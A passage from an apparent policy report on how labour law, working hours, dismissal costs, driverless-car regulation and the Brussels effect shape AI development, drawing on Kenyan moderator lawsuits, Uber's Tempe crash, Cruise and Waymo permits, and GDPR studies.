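Developers rarely employ these workers directly. In Kenya, Meta used outsourcing firms for moderation and annotation, according to SOMO's *Kenya*. The best known of these firms is Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Kenya and Uganda. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had paid Sama $12.50 an hour for workers to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

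Pay has stayed low. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, most of them graduates. In the month before the survey, men earned an average of 26,107 shillings (about $200) from their main employer or platform, and women 21,850 (about $170). Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover their living and work costs. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month. The sample is small and may over-represent people with grievances, because a workers' association helped run the survey during mass layoffs.

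The contracts shift risk onto the workers. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes workers whom a firm put "on the bench", without pay but required to remain on call, sometimes for months. Software scored them on speed and accuracy, and they could lose a bonus or a contract if their scores dropped slightly.

Conditions are often poor elsewhere too. In 2023, the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, and 34 said that it had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 American data workers by a trade union and the campaign group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour. The typical worker got only 29 paid hours a week, which comes to about $22,600 a year.

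### Trauma and the Kenyan lawsuits

Much of the evidence on psychological harm comes from people who removed violent posts from Facebook. Their job differs from labelling training data, but both can involve looking at such material all day. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that in May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama over working conditions, and that 43 others began a second case in March 2023. The second group argued that Meta was also responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. About 185 moderators eventually joined, and Newsday reported that they sought $1.6 billion in compensation.

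A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital assessed 144 of the moderators for the court and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81 per cent. They had volunteered for the assessment and stood to gain from a diagnosis, and there was no comparison group. The figure therefore can't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but it is too high to dismiss.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims, but the Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and let both cases proceed (Conflict of Laws, a legal blog). In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators (Ground News, *Kenya*, 2026). In August another 30 sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Kenya's courts have therefore been less lenient towards employers than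 the country's reputation for cheap labour suggests, but the moderators waited more than three years for a ruling. In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

### A bill to shield foreign clients

Two months after the appeal ruling, Aaron Cheruiyot, the majority leader in Kenya's Senate, proposed the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. Kenyans.co.ke quotes him as saying that it would make the country "more attractive for investment". Under the bill, workers could bring claims against the local outsourcing firm but not against its foreign client. The firm would also have to provide the tools workers need, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*.

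The Senate passed the bill. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, told the Nation newspaper that the bill favours companies over workers' rights. Opponents of stricter rules warned that foreign firms might move jobs elsewhere. Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court and alleged that Meta and Sama had lobbied for it after losing the appeal (Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*).

By July 2026 the bill was before Kenya's National Assembly. The majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, said it would recognise remote workers as employees for the first time (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026). That would be a gain for people who now have no legal employer, but labour leaders want changes to three clauses that they say shield multinational companies (Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, 2026).

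A claim against a contractor may also be worth little once its client leaves. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi because Meta had ended its contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Another Kenyan bill, from 2025, would instead let people sue foreign companies that have never registered in the country, according to The Star (2025).

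### Who gains from cheap data work

When a country tolerates harm to workers, the advantage in AI often goes to another country. Kenya gets low-paid jobs that can disappear when a client leaves, while the labelled data goes to developers abroad, mostly American ones. Joan Kinyua, who heads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, compares the country's educated young workers to a cake that governments give away without asking for protections in return (AI Now Institute, *Reframing Impact*, 2026).

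Even for the United States, the advantage from low wages is probably tiny. If the 1,108 people whom Sama laid off had each earned $200 a month, they would have earned about $2.7 million a year in total. Tripling their pay would have added $5.3 million, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the $65 billion that Meta planned to invest in AI in 2025. Any developer with money can also hire the same outsourcing firms, so cheap Kenyan labour doesn't put American companies ahead of French or Japanese ones.

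Avoiding liability could save a client much more. The moderators' claim for $1.6 billion is about 600 times that yearly wage bill, though courts rarely award the full amount claimed. This may explain why companies would care more about who can be sued than about the minimum wage. An EU directive that will require very large companies to check their suppliers for abuses could shift some of the responsibility back to clients.

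### The shift to expert annotators

Since 2025 developers have relied more on experts, because their models can already do much of what untrained people could train them to do. Doctors, lawyers and programmers now write difficult problems and grade the answers. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. The following month Mercor, an American company that recruits such experts, said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors an average of over $85 an hour. Three hours' work at that rate pays more than the men in the Kenyan survey earned in a month.

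The shift makes low wages matter even less to who leads in AI, because knowledge is now the scarce input and developers pay well for it. But the shift doesn't help the people who did the earlier work. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value his experience.

### 996 in China and the United States

In the 2010s many Chinese technology companies expected staff to work from 9am to 9pm, six days a week, a schedule known as 996. A backlash began around 2019, and in 2021 a high court barred employers from forcing the schedule on workers, according to KQED. The Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry did this by publishing model cases for judges and arbitrators to follow. In one case, arbitrators ordered a courier company to pay 8,000 yuan (about $1,200), a month's wages, to a man it had dismissed for refusing to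 work 996.

The 996 schedule was already illegal under Chinese law, which sets a normal week of 40 hours and limits overtime to 36 hours a month. Even with two hours off each day for meals, working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week comes to 60 hours a week, or about 87 hours of overtime a month.

Enforcement of limits on working hours has been weak. Employees of Chinese companies worked about 49 hours a week on average in 2024, no less than in 2021. In early 2025 the appliance maker Midea told office staff to leave by 6.20pm, and the drone maker DJI began sending people home at 9pm. Both rules made the news, which suggests they were unusual.

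American law is laxer on paper than EU law. It sets no limit on an adult's working week, and most salaried software engineers have no right to overtime pay. The EU generally limits the week to an average of 48 hours, though some countries let employees agree to work longer.

Some American AI companies now openly ask for the hours that China's top court condemned. Fortune (2025) reports that start-ups, especially in AI, were asking new employees to accept 72-hour weeks. FastAIJobs' *The 996 Question* counted 1,338 AI start-up job postings that state their hours, though some of these may not demand 72. Quartz reports that company card data from the payments firm Ramp show more Saturday spending in San Francisco in 2025 than in earlier years, mostly on food and office costs. The journalist Lora Kelley told KQED she thinks some people really work these hours and others post about them to look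 committed.

Long hours are not necessary for strong results either. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says that his staff do no overtime and have no performance targets (Royle (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t do overtime*). He is not a neutral source, but DeepSeek's models unsettled American developers more than those of any other Chinese company.

### What long hours produce

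In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, John Pencavel (2015) studied British munitions workers in the First World War, whose output was easy to count. Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and workers who put in 70 hours produced little more than those who put in 56. If AI work followed the same pattern, a company that moved its staff from 56 hours a week to 72 would gain almost no output from the extra 16 hours.

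In *Working Hours and Productivity* (2017), Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann found signs of fatigue at much shorter hours. In a Dutch call centre where most agents worked part-time, 1 per cent more working time led to only about 0.9 per cent more calls.

Neither study measured programmers or researchers. Tired engineers may make expensive mistakes, but someone who checks an experiment at 9pm instead of the next morning can save half a day. Long hours may therefore help for a few weeks before a launch and still be wasteful as a permanent schedule. They also harm health. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimate that people who work 55 hours or more a week have a 35 per cent higher risk of stroke than those who work 35 to 40.

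### Why costly layoffs might deter risky projects

Europe's rules on dismissal may matter more to AI than its rules on working hours. Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste argue that laying people off costs so much in Europe that companies avoid projects likely to fail. Mario Draghi adopted the argument in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

*Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) measures the cost per job of about 250 layoff plans at listed companies, in months of average salary. The German chip maker Infineon, for example, set aside €140 million to cut 500 jobs, or €280,000 per job. Its average salary was €67,000 a year, so each job cut cost about 50 months' pay. The average cost was 7 months' pay in the United States, 31 in Germany, 38 in France and 52 in Italy. It was 3.3 in Denmark and 2.5 in Switzerland, though the Swiss figure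 comes from very few cases.

Coatanlem and Coste give the example of a company with five software projects, each needing 20 million in research. One succeeds and is worth 400 million. The other four fail, and the company has to dismiss their staff. They assume that each project employs as many people as a business with 100 million in revenue, which would spend about 40 million a year on staff, about 80 per cent of it on salaries. In Germany, dismissal costs 31 months of those salaries, or about 85 million per failure, so the company loses 40 million overall (400 − (5 × 20) − (4 × 85) = −40). In the United States, each failure costs 19 million, and the same five projects earn 224 million.

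The table extends their calculation to Denmark and adds a case in which each failed team costs 20 million a year instead of 40 million.

| | United States | Germany | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff cost, months of salary | 7 | 31 | 3.3 |
| Layoff cost per failed project | 19 million | 85 million | 9 million |
| Profit from five projects | 224 million | −40 million | 264 million |
| Profit if failed teams are half the size | 263 million | 131 million | 282 million |

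The smaller team is more realistic, because a project that has spent only 20 million on research can hardly have a payroll of 40 million a year unless it hired in expectation of a success and then failed. With half the staff, the German company makes a profit, but only half as much as the American company.

Coatanlem and Coste also overstate how much risk the costs rule out. They put the limit for German companies at a failure rate of about 50 per cent, but on their own figures a German project breaks even at a failure rate of 78 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for an American one. Projects with failure rates between 78 and 91 per cent still make sense in the United States but not in Germany, and frontier AI has had many of them.

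Job protection can affect how fast companies move into AI, as well as how much the move costs. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft, Google and Meta had each announced at least 10,000 layoffs, and they moved the savings into AI. Meta then hired about 10,000 engineers. In France, a company that has just made people redundant cannot hire others with similar skills for a year, so a court might have blocked such a switch.

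### How well the argument holds up

These estimates of layoff costs are probably too high for AI companies. Severance pay usually rises with years of service, and many of the European figures come from banks and former telephone monopolies with long-serving staff. Coatanlem and Coste acknowledge that the Italian average is about twice what they have seen in business. A three-year-old start-up in Paris would pay far less than 38 months' salary.

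They reply that companies with more than 1,000 employees do over 80 per cent of American technology research, and that costly failure at large firms also lowers the returns of the investors who fund start-ups. Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* reports their estimate that European venture funds should earn about four percentage points less a year than American ones. The actual gap between 1998 and 2018 was about five points. This gives their argument some support, but smaller markets and scarcer capital would also lower returns, and privacy law may have done so towards the end of the period.

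Their main evidence of cause and effect comes from Denmark, which reformed its labour market in 1994. Private research spending there rose by 125 per cent over eight years from the mid-1990s, compared with 60 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in Germany. But the reform mainly changed unemployment benefits and training, and Danish employers could already dismiss people cheaply. Finland's research spending rose just as fast without the same reform.

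Other economists have found that job protection can encourage innovation. In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) compared American states, which adopted laws against unjust dismissal at different times. Innovation and the creation of new firms increased where the laws came in. They argue that the laws give an employee with a valuable idea less reason to fear that her employer will fire her and keep the rewards. They also found a similar effect of strict dismissal laws in five countries between 1970 and 2002, according to NBER's *Labor Laws and Innovation*.

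*Penalizing Underdogs* also looked at job protection laws in American states, but separated lagging companies from leaders. Under these laws, lagging companies produced fewer and less influential patents, because they made fewer radical innovations that required a change of staff. Griffith and Macartney, in *Employment Protection Legislation, Multinational Firms and Innovation*, found that multinational companies put more of their innovative work in countries with strong protection, but more of their technologically advanced work in countries with weak protection.

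Strong job protection probably suits industries that improve their products step by step, such as cars and machinery, because experienced staff stay and pass on what they know. Kleinknecht (2026) makes this argument about rigid labour markets in general. Strong protection suits AI less well, since many companies have had to replace one set of skills with another very quickly. Europe mostly lags in AI, and *Penalizing Underdogs* found the harm from job protection among laggards.

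### Protecting workers without protecting jobs

A country can make dismissal cheap for employers and still support the workers they dismiss. Denmark does this with unemployment benefits for up to two years, retraining and help with finding work, a combination known as flexicurity. In the worked example, Denmark does slightly better than the United States while giving workers much more security. Much of the cost shifts to taxpayers and contributors to the insurance funds.

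Coatanlem and Coste want other European countries to copy Denmark for only the best-paid 10 per cent of employees, who include most engineers. Dismissing these employees would become easier, while the other 90 per cent would keep their present protection. Coatanlem and Coste argue that highly paid staff usually find new work within months.

However, they overstate the generosity of the Danish safety net, which they say pays 90 per cent of a person's previous salary, up to about €21,000 a month. The limit is about 21,000 Danish kroner, or €2,800. Without private insurance, an engineer who earned €7,000 a month would get 40 per cent of her salary. Easier dismissal would therefore cost well-paid staff more than the proposal implies, which matters for winning their consent.

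Another answer is portable benefits, which belong to the worker rather than the job, so workers keep them after a dismissal. Since 2003 Austrian employers have paid 1.53 per cent of each new employee's wages into a severance account that the employee keeps when changing jobs. The employer pays a little every month instead of a large sum when a project fails. After ten years, though, an account holds only about two months' pay. It replaces part of the compensation for losing a job but doesn't provide an income during a long search for another.

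Neither Denmark nor Switzerland has produced a leading AI developer, although both are small and have strong pharmaceutical industries that take similar risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research offices in Zurich, so some of the benefit of Switzerland's flexible labour market goes to American companies.

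## Road testing: driverless cars under strict and lax rules

Driverless cars are the closest thing to a direct test of how much lax rules help. States and countries have set very different rules for the same cars, and American companies must report their crashes to the federal government. Road rules also decide whether an AI developer may use its product at all, whereas labour law affects its costs.

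### What each place required

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an order that let companies run automated cars with or without a person inside. Someone had to be able to direct the car if necessary, but could do so from elsewhere. Companies didn't have to apply for anything. The state's transport department advertised that it required "no special permits or licensing", Voice Media Group reported.

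A second order, in March 2018, asked companies testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that each car met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely if its system failed, and was registered and insured. Companies could send this statement up to 60 days after testing began, and the state had no process for checking it, according to the federal accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Arizona put much of the order into law in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

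California has required a permit for tests with a safety driver since 2014. Since April 2018 it has also offered a permit for tests without a safety driver, for companies that have done extensive trials in controlled conditions and monitor the car remotely at all times. A company needs a third permit to serve the public, and must also get approval from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers.

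Companies testing in California also had to report how often the software handed over control or the driver took it back. Critics pointed out that a company could improve its numbers by letting the software hold on for longer in risky situations. In April 2026 the state replaced these reports with data on hard braking, system failures and stranded cars. It also began to require 50,000 test miles at each stage and a structured argument that the car is safe, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). (The DMV is the Department of Motor Vehicles.)

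In China, cities issue the permits. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had to test with a safety operator in the driver's seat and then in the passenger seat before Wuhan let it carry paying passengers with no staff on board. The driverless service started with five cars, in daylight, in an area of 13 square kilometres. Wuhan required more than Arizona did, but it let the service grow unusually quickly, to some 400 cars by mid-2024.

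Germany and the UK passed national laws first. Germany's 2021 law requires federal approval of the car, state approval of the area where it will drive, and a human supervisor who can switch it off remotely. In the UK, companies can test without a permit if a driver or remote operator is ready to take over. A 2024 law allows cars that need no such person, provided they are as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the government doesn't expect it to be fully in force until late 2027. The government allowed for pilot services from spring 2026.

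| Place | Needed before driving without a human | First paid driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Nothing beyond normal registration until 2018, then a written statement | October 2020 (Waymo) |
| California | A permit for each stage, plus approval to charge fares | June 2022 (Cruise) |
| Wuhan | City permits, after tests with staff on board | August 2022 (Baidu) |
| Germany | Approval of the car and the area, and a remote supervisor | None by the end of 2025 |
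| UK | A permit under the new law | None by the end of 2025 |

### How much of Arizona's lead came from its rules

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project in California, started testing without a driver in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017. It got California's first permit to do the same in October 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). Arizona's lax rules therefore let it start about a year earlier.

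But Waymo was slow to use the freedom it had. The NTSB found that Waymo still hadn't begun driverless tests in California more than a year after getting its permit. In Phoenix, where the state asked for almost nothing, Waymo took three years to get from its first driverless tests to a driverless public service. Waymo (2020) reports that only 5 to 10 per cent of its rides that year were driverless before the public launch, and that those were all for a small group of testers who had signed confidentiality agreements. Waymo must have spent most of those three years making the car good enough.

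The later stages of approval in California took longer. The state gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo their deployment permits in September 2021 (California DMV (2021)), but Waymo couldn't charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. The utilities commission took about eight months to decide on Waymo's application. During that time the city's transportation authority asked it to refuse, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours.

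### The death in Tempe

Uber began testing in San Francisco in December 2016 without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person was monitoring the car. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and a day after ending the tests Uber trucked the cars to Arizona (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads" (Lincoln Daily News, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Uber already had research ties in Arizona, so it may have been planning the move anyway.

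On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

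The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for a second in such cases and rely on the operator instead, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator was looking at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's "insufficient oversight". Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded with guidance that asks for a second operator, or one with enhanced training, at speeds above 25 miles an hour. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one before the crash, so such a rule might have saved Herzberg's life. Requiring a California permit might not have saved her, because Uber had obtained one in March 2017 and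 it did not change how the company ran its cars in Arizona.

After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere, and Arizona suspended the company's right to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, with a Pennsylvania permit, two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora. Other developers in Arizona lost very little. The state left its testing rules unchanged, and Waymo opened its driverless service in the same metropolitan area two and a half years after the crash.

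### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Strict permits didn't prevent accidents in California. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023 and one collided with a fire truck. This happened days after the company won approval to charge fares around the clock. The Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it thought too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

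On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then started again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permits after officials said it had shown them a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and in late 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

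Cruise's statements to the regulator probably did it as much harm as the accident. Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer with operations in California and China, lost its California permit after one of its cars hit a road divider in October 2021, but the DMV reinstated the permit the following year. Waymo kept its permits throughout and took over the market, carrying 1.37 million passengers a month in California by September 2025.

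### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo opened freeways to ordinary riders in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026, after its cars drove into stretches closed for construction, and restarted in Phoenix on 29 July (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The mistakes had happened in both Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

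The fix failed, and on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", after three of its cars entered a closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return, though it can keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

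Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Austin and Miami (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Riders in Arizona lost a service after a California order that didn't apply to them. But the order was much milder than Cruise's punishment. The April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict where a company drives instead of taking away its permit, so Waymo kept its business on city streets.

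### Fleets, distances and crashes

The companies supplied almost all the figures in the next table. Waymo's come from its own safety data (Waymo), ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* and The Verge Today. Baidu's distance and number of cities come from 杨 (2026), *百度Q3财报*, a report on the company's quarterly results.

| | Waymo | Baidu's Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | More than 3,800 cars recalled in 2026 | More than 1,000 cars in 2025 |
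| Paid rides | About 500,000 a week (May 2026) | More than 250,000 a week (October 2025) |
| Total distance | 271 million miles with no driver (June 2026) | 242 million miles in autonomous mode (October 2026) |
| Reach | 15 American metropolitan areas | 30 cities in China and abroad |
| Injury crashes | 0.67 per million miles, 82 per cent below human drivers | "Excellent" safety record, no rate given |

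Baidu's total includes miles with safety staff on board, so Waymo's lead is larger than it looks. Waymo is also adding miles faster. It had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 and averaged about 48 million a quarter over the next nine months, while Baidu drove about 21 million in the third quarter of 2026. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each reported more than 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026.

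*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) provides an independent check. IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer that caused injuries. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

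Waymo's crash rates give no sign that it drives more carelessly where the rules are laxer. It reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Comparisons with human drivers in each city are less reliable. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that it has 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the institute estimates that it has 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds worth reporting to the police.

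China has no public database like the American one, so outsiders can't check what its operators say. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, and the public learned of it mainly from videos on social media.

### Whether accidents cost more time than permits

The crash set Uber back more than California's permit requirement did. Uber got its California permit less than three months after refusing to apply for one, and it caused much of that delay itself. The crash kept it off public roads for nine months.

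That doesn't prove that permits save time on average, because most companies that tested in Arizona never killed anyone. A permit that takes three months saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of a nine-month shutdown by at least 33 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from a permit. If an accident would instead end a programme that had another ten years to run, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points is enough. Cruise shows that an accident can end a programme, even when the company holds every permit.

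Keeping driverless cars off the road can also lead to serious injuries. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Uber's car couldn't reliably recognise a pedestrian in 2018, and Arizona had no way of telling whether it was as safe as Waymo's, because the state didn't ask for evidence.

### Who kept the gains

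Arizona got an early driverless service and some jobs, but one person died. Waymo, the leading company, kept its headquarters and most of its engineers in California, and most of the business stayed there too. Once the cars were ready, a large market mattered more than easy rules. Through June 2026 Waymo had driven 150 million miles in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, compared with 92 million in Phoenix.

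The United States as a whole benefited from having one permissive state where a Californian company could start a year early. But that early start doesn't explain much of the American lead over China, because paid driverless rides began in San Francisco and Wuhan within two months of each other.

California has lost some business because of its strict rules. Pony.ai moved its operations out of the state after its permit troubles and now runs cars in China, though it was already operating there and would probably have grown there anyway. The effect is clearer for trucks. California banned driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and Aurora launched its driverless trucks in Texas in May 2025. Aurora is an American company, so the United States did not lose this business.

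The comparison with Europe gives the strongest support to the case for lax rules, since neither Germany nor the UK had a driverless taxi service five years after Phoenix got one. But driverless taxis had been legal in Germany since 2021, and no company was ready to run them under the law's conditions. The UK has a well-funded developer, Wayve, which can test at home with a safety driver. Baidu was also testing in London in autumn 2026, with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. If the UK had opened its roads to driverless taxis earlier, Baidu and Waymo would have been better placed than any British company to take the market.

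## How stricter standards spread abroad

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida after an order that applied only in California. Companies often follow a strict rule in places that don't require it, because one version of a product is easier to run than several. If a developer follows the strictest rule everywhere, lax rules at home give it no advantage.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the spread of EU standards abroad its name. She argued that the EU can set standards for much of the world without treaties or threats, because foreign companies want to sell to Europeans. The effect is de facto when companies apply an EU rule to their business elsewhere, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws.

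A foreign standard that companies follow in order to export can later become law in their own country. A company that has already paid to meet the EU standard has a reason to ask its own government to impose it on competitors that don't export. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies selling AI to Europe will do this.

### Bradford's five conditions

In a later article, Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out what a government needs for its rules to spread through the market:

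1. **Market size.** Foreign companies must find its market too valuable to give up. American car makers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU rule on recycling old cars hardly affected them, while Korean and Japanese makers adapted.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** Its officials must have the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. **Strict rules.** Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company that meets them usually meets the others too.
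4. **Inelastic targets.** What it regulates must be unable to move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but capital can leave, so food safety rules spread more easily than a tax on financial trading.
5. **Non-divisibility.** A company must find it cheaper or easier to keep one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

If non-divisibility does not hold, a foreign company can follow EU rules in Europe without applying them elsewhere. The table applies the five conditions to the main parts of the AI business.

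| | AI model | Chatbot | Training dataset | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Large: about 450 million consumers | Large | Matters only through the products trained on the data | Matters little: a site abroad can serve Europeans |
| Regulatory capacity | The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models | EU and national regulators | Weak when the copying happens abroad | Covers only sites in the EU |
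| Strict rules | Strict for the most capable models | Mostly privacy and disclosure duties | Copyright owners can opt out; the UK is stricter | Carbon price, and efficiency limits in some countries |
| Inelastic target | Yes, because the users stay in Europe | Yes | No, because training can move | No, because new sites can go elsewhere |
| Non-divisible | Partly | Rarely | Mostly, once the model has learned from the data | No |

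The Brussels effect has little influence on data centres, because their pollution is local and a company can build to one standard in Frankfurt and another in Mississippi. The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement, but not for the carbon emitted in running a chatbot. The AI Act requires developers to document how much energy they used to train a general-purpose model, but it doesn't limit the amount.

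Chatbots are divisible too, meaning that companies can offer different products in different places, as the long gaps between American and European launches show. Companies can also change a notice or switch off a feature by country.

One country's rules on training data can affect a model's users abroad. If a developer leaves out articles whose owners opted out under EU law, users in every country get a model trained without them. Training a second model for the rest of the world would be expensive. But the developer may ignore the opt-outs if it trains abroad and EU law doesn't reach it there.

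Scholars disagree about whether EU rules for AI models will spread abroad, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and documentation, because building the model is the expensive part and keeping two sets of paperwork costs little. Iradukunda disagrees because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes safety measures for the model itself, which would be costly to customise for each market.

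Both can be right about different duties. A developer that tests whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, or trains it to refuse such requests, has done so for all its users. But it can still withhold the test report from governments that don't ask for it.

### What the GDPR changed outside Europe

The GDPR is the usual evidence for the Brussels effect. Greenleaf, in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, found that 172 countries had such laws by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted one since Sweden passed the first in 1973, and the average since 2020 has been 5.4. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, give a lower figure, probably because they define such laws more narrowly.

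Neither count measures the GDPR's influence, because many of the laws predate it. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concludes that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones, and countries often revise towards the European model. Albania's new law of December 2024 openly aligns with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a Washington research centre. But Albania hopes to join the EU, which would require it to align anyway.

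Governments also copy the GDPR to keep personal data flowing from the EU. The European Commission can declare a country's protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a status known as adequacy, which lets companies send personal data there without extra safeguards. Japan already had a privacy law, but it had to accept supplementary rules for data from Europe to get this status. This bargain is between governments and doesn't depend on companies' lobbying.

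Companies have been slower to change than lawmakers. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck visited 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries in January 2025. Cookie banners appeared in all ten countries on 28 per cent of the sites, which they call a moderate Brussels effect. Other sites treated visitors differently by location. Of the 72 that showed banners in exactly two countries, 68 did so in Germany and Spain, the only EU countries in the study.

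Yu and colleagues found that the same sites connected to 50.5 per cent fewer trackers when the visitor came from Germany or Spain than when the visitor came from elsewhere. They therefore describe EU law mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans but does little for others. The study can't prove that the law caused the difference, but the difference is hard to explain otherwise because the sites were the same.

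Enforcement explains part of the gap between copied laws and changed behaviour. By March 2026 EU regulators had issued 833 fines, totalling €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil's law closely follows the GDPR, but its regulator has mostly punished data breaches rather than tracking, and far fewer of the popular sites showed banners there. The evidence is mixed, though, because about the same share of sites connected to a tracker in Brazil as in Germany and Spain. Some sites may have extended their European settings to Brazil without adding a banner. Yu and colleagues found no major enforcement actions over tracking in India, Singapore or South Africa, though all three require consent.

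Ylönen argues in *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* that some companies also lobby foreign governments for laws that look European but are weaker, and that this happened with the GDPR. Such a law appears to narrow the gap with Europe's rules but leaves developers almost as free to use data as before.

### How the AI Act reaches models trained abroad

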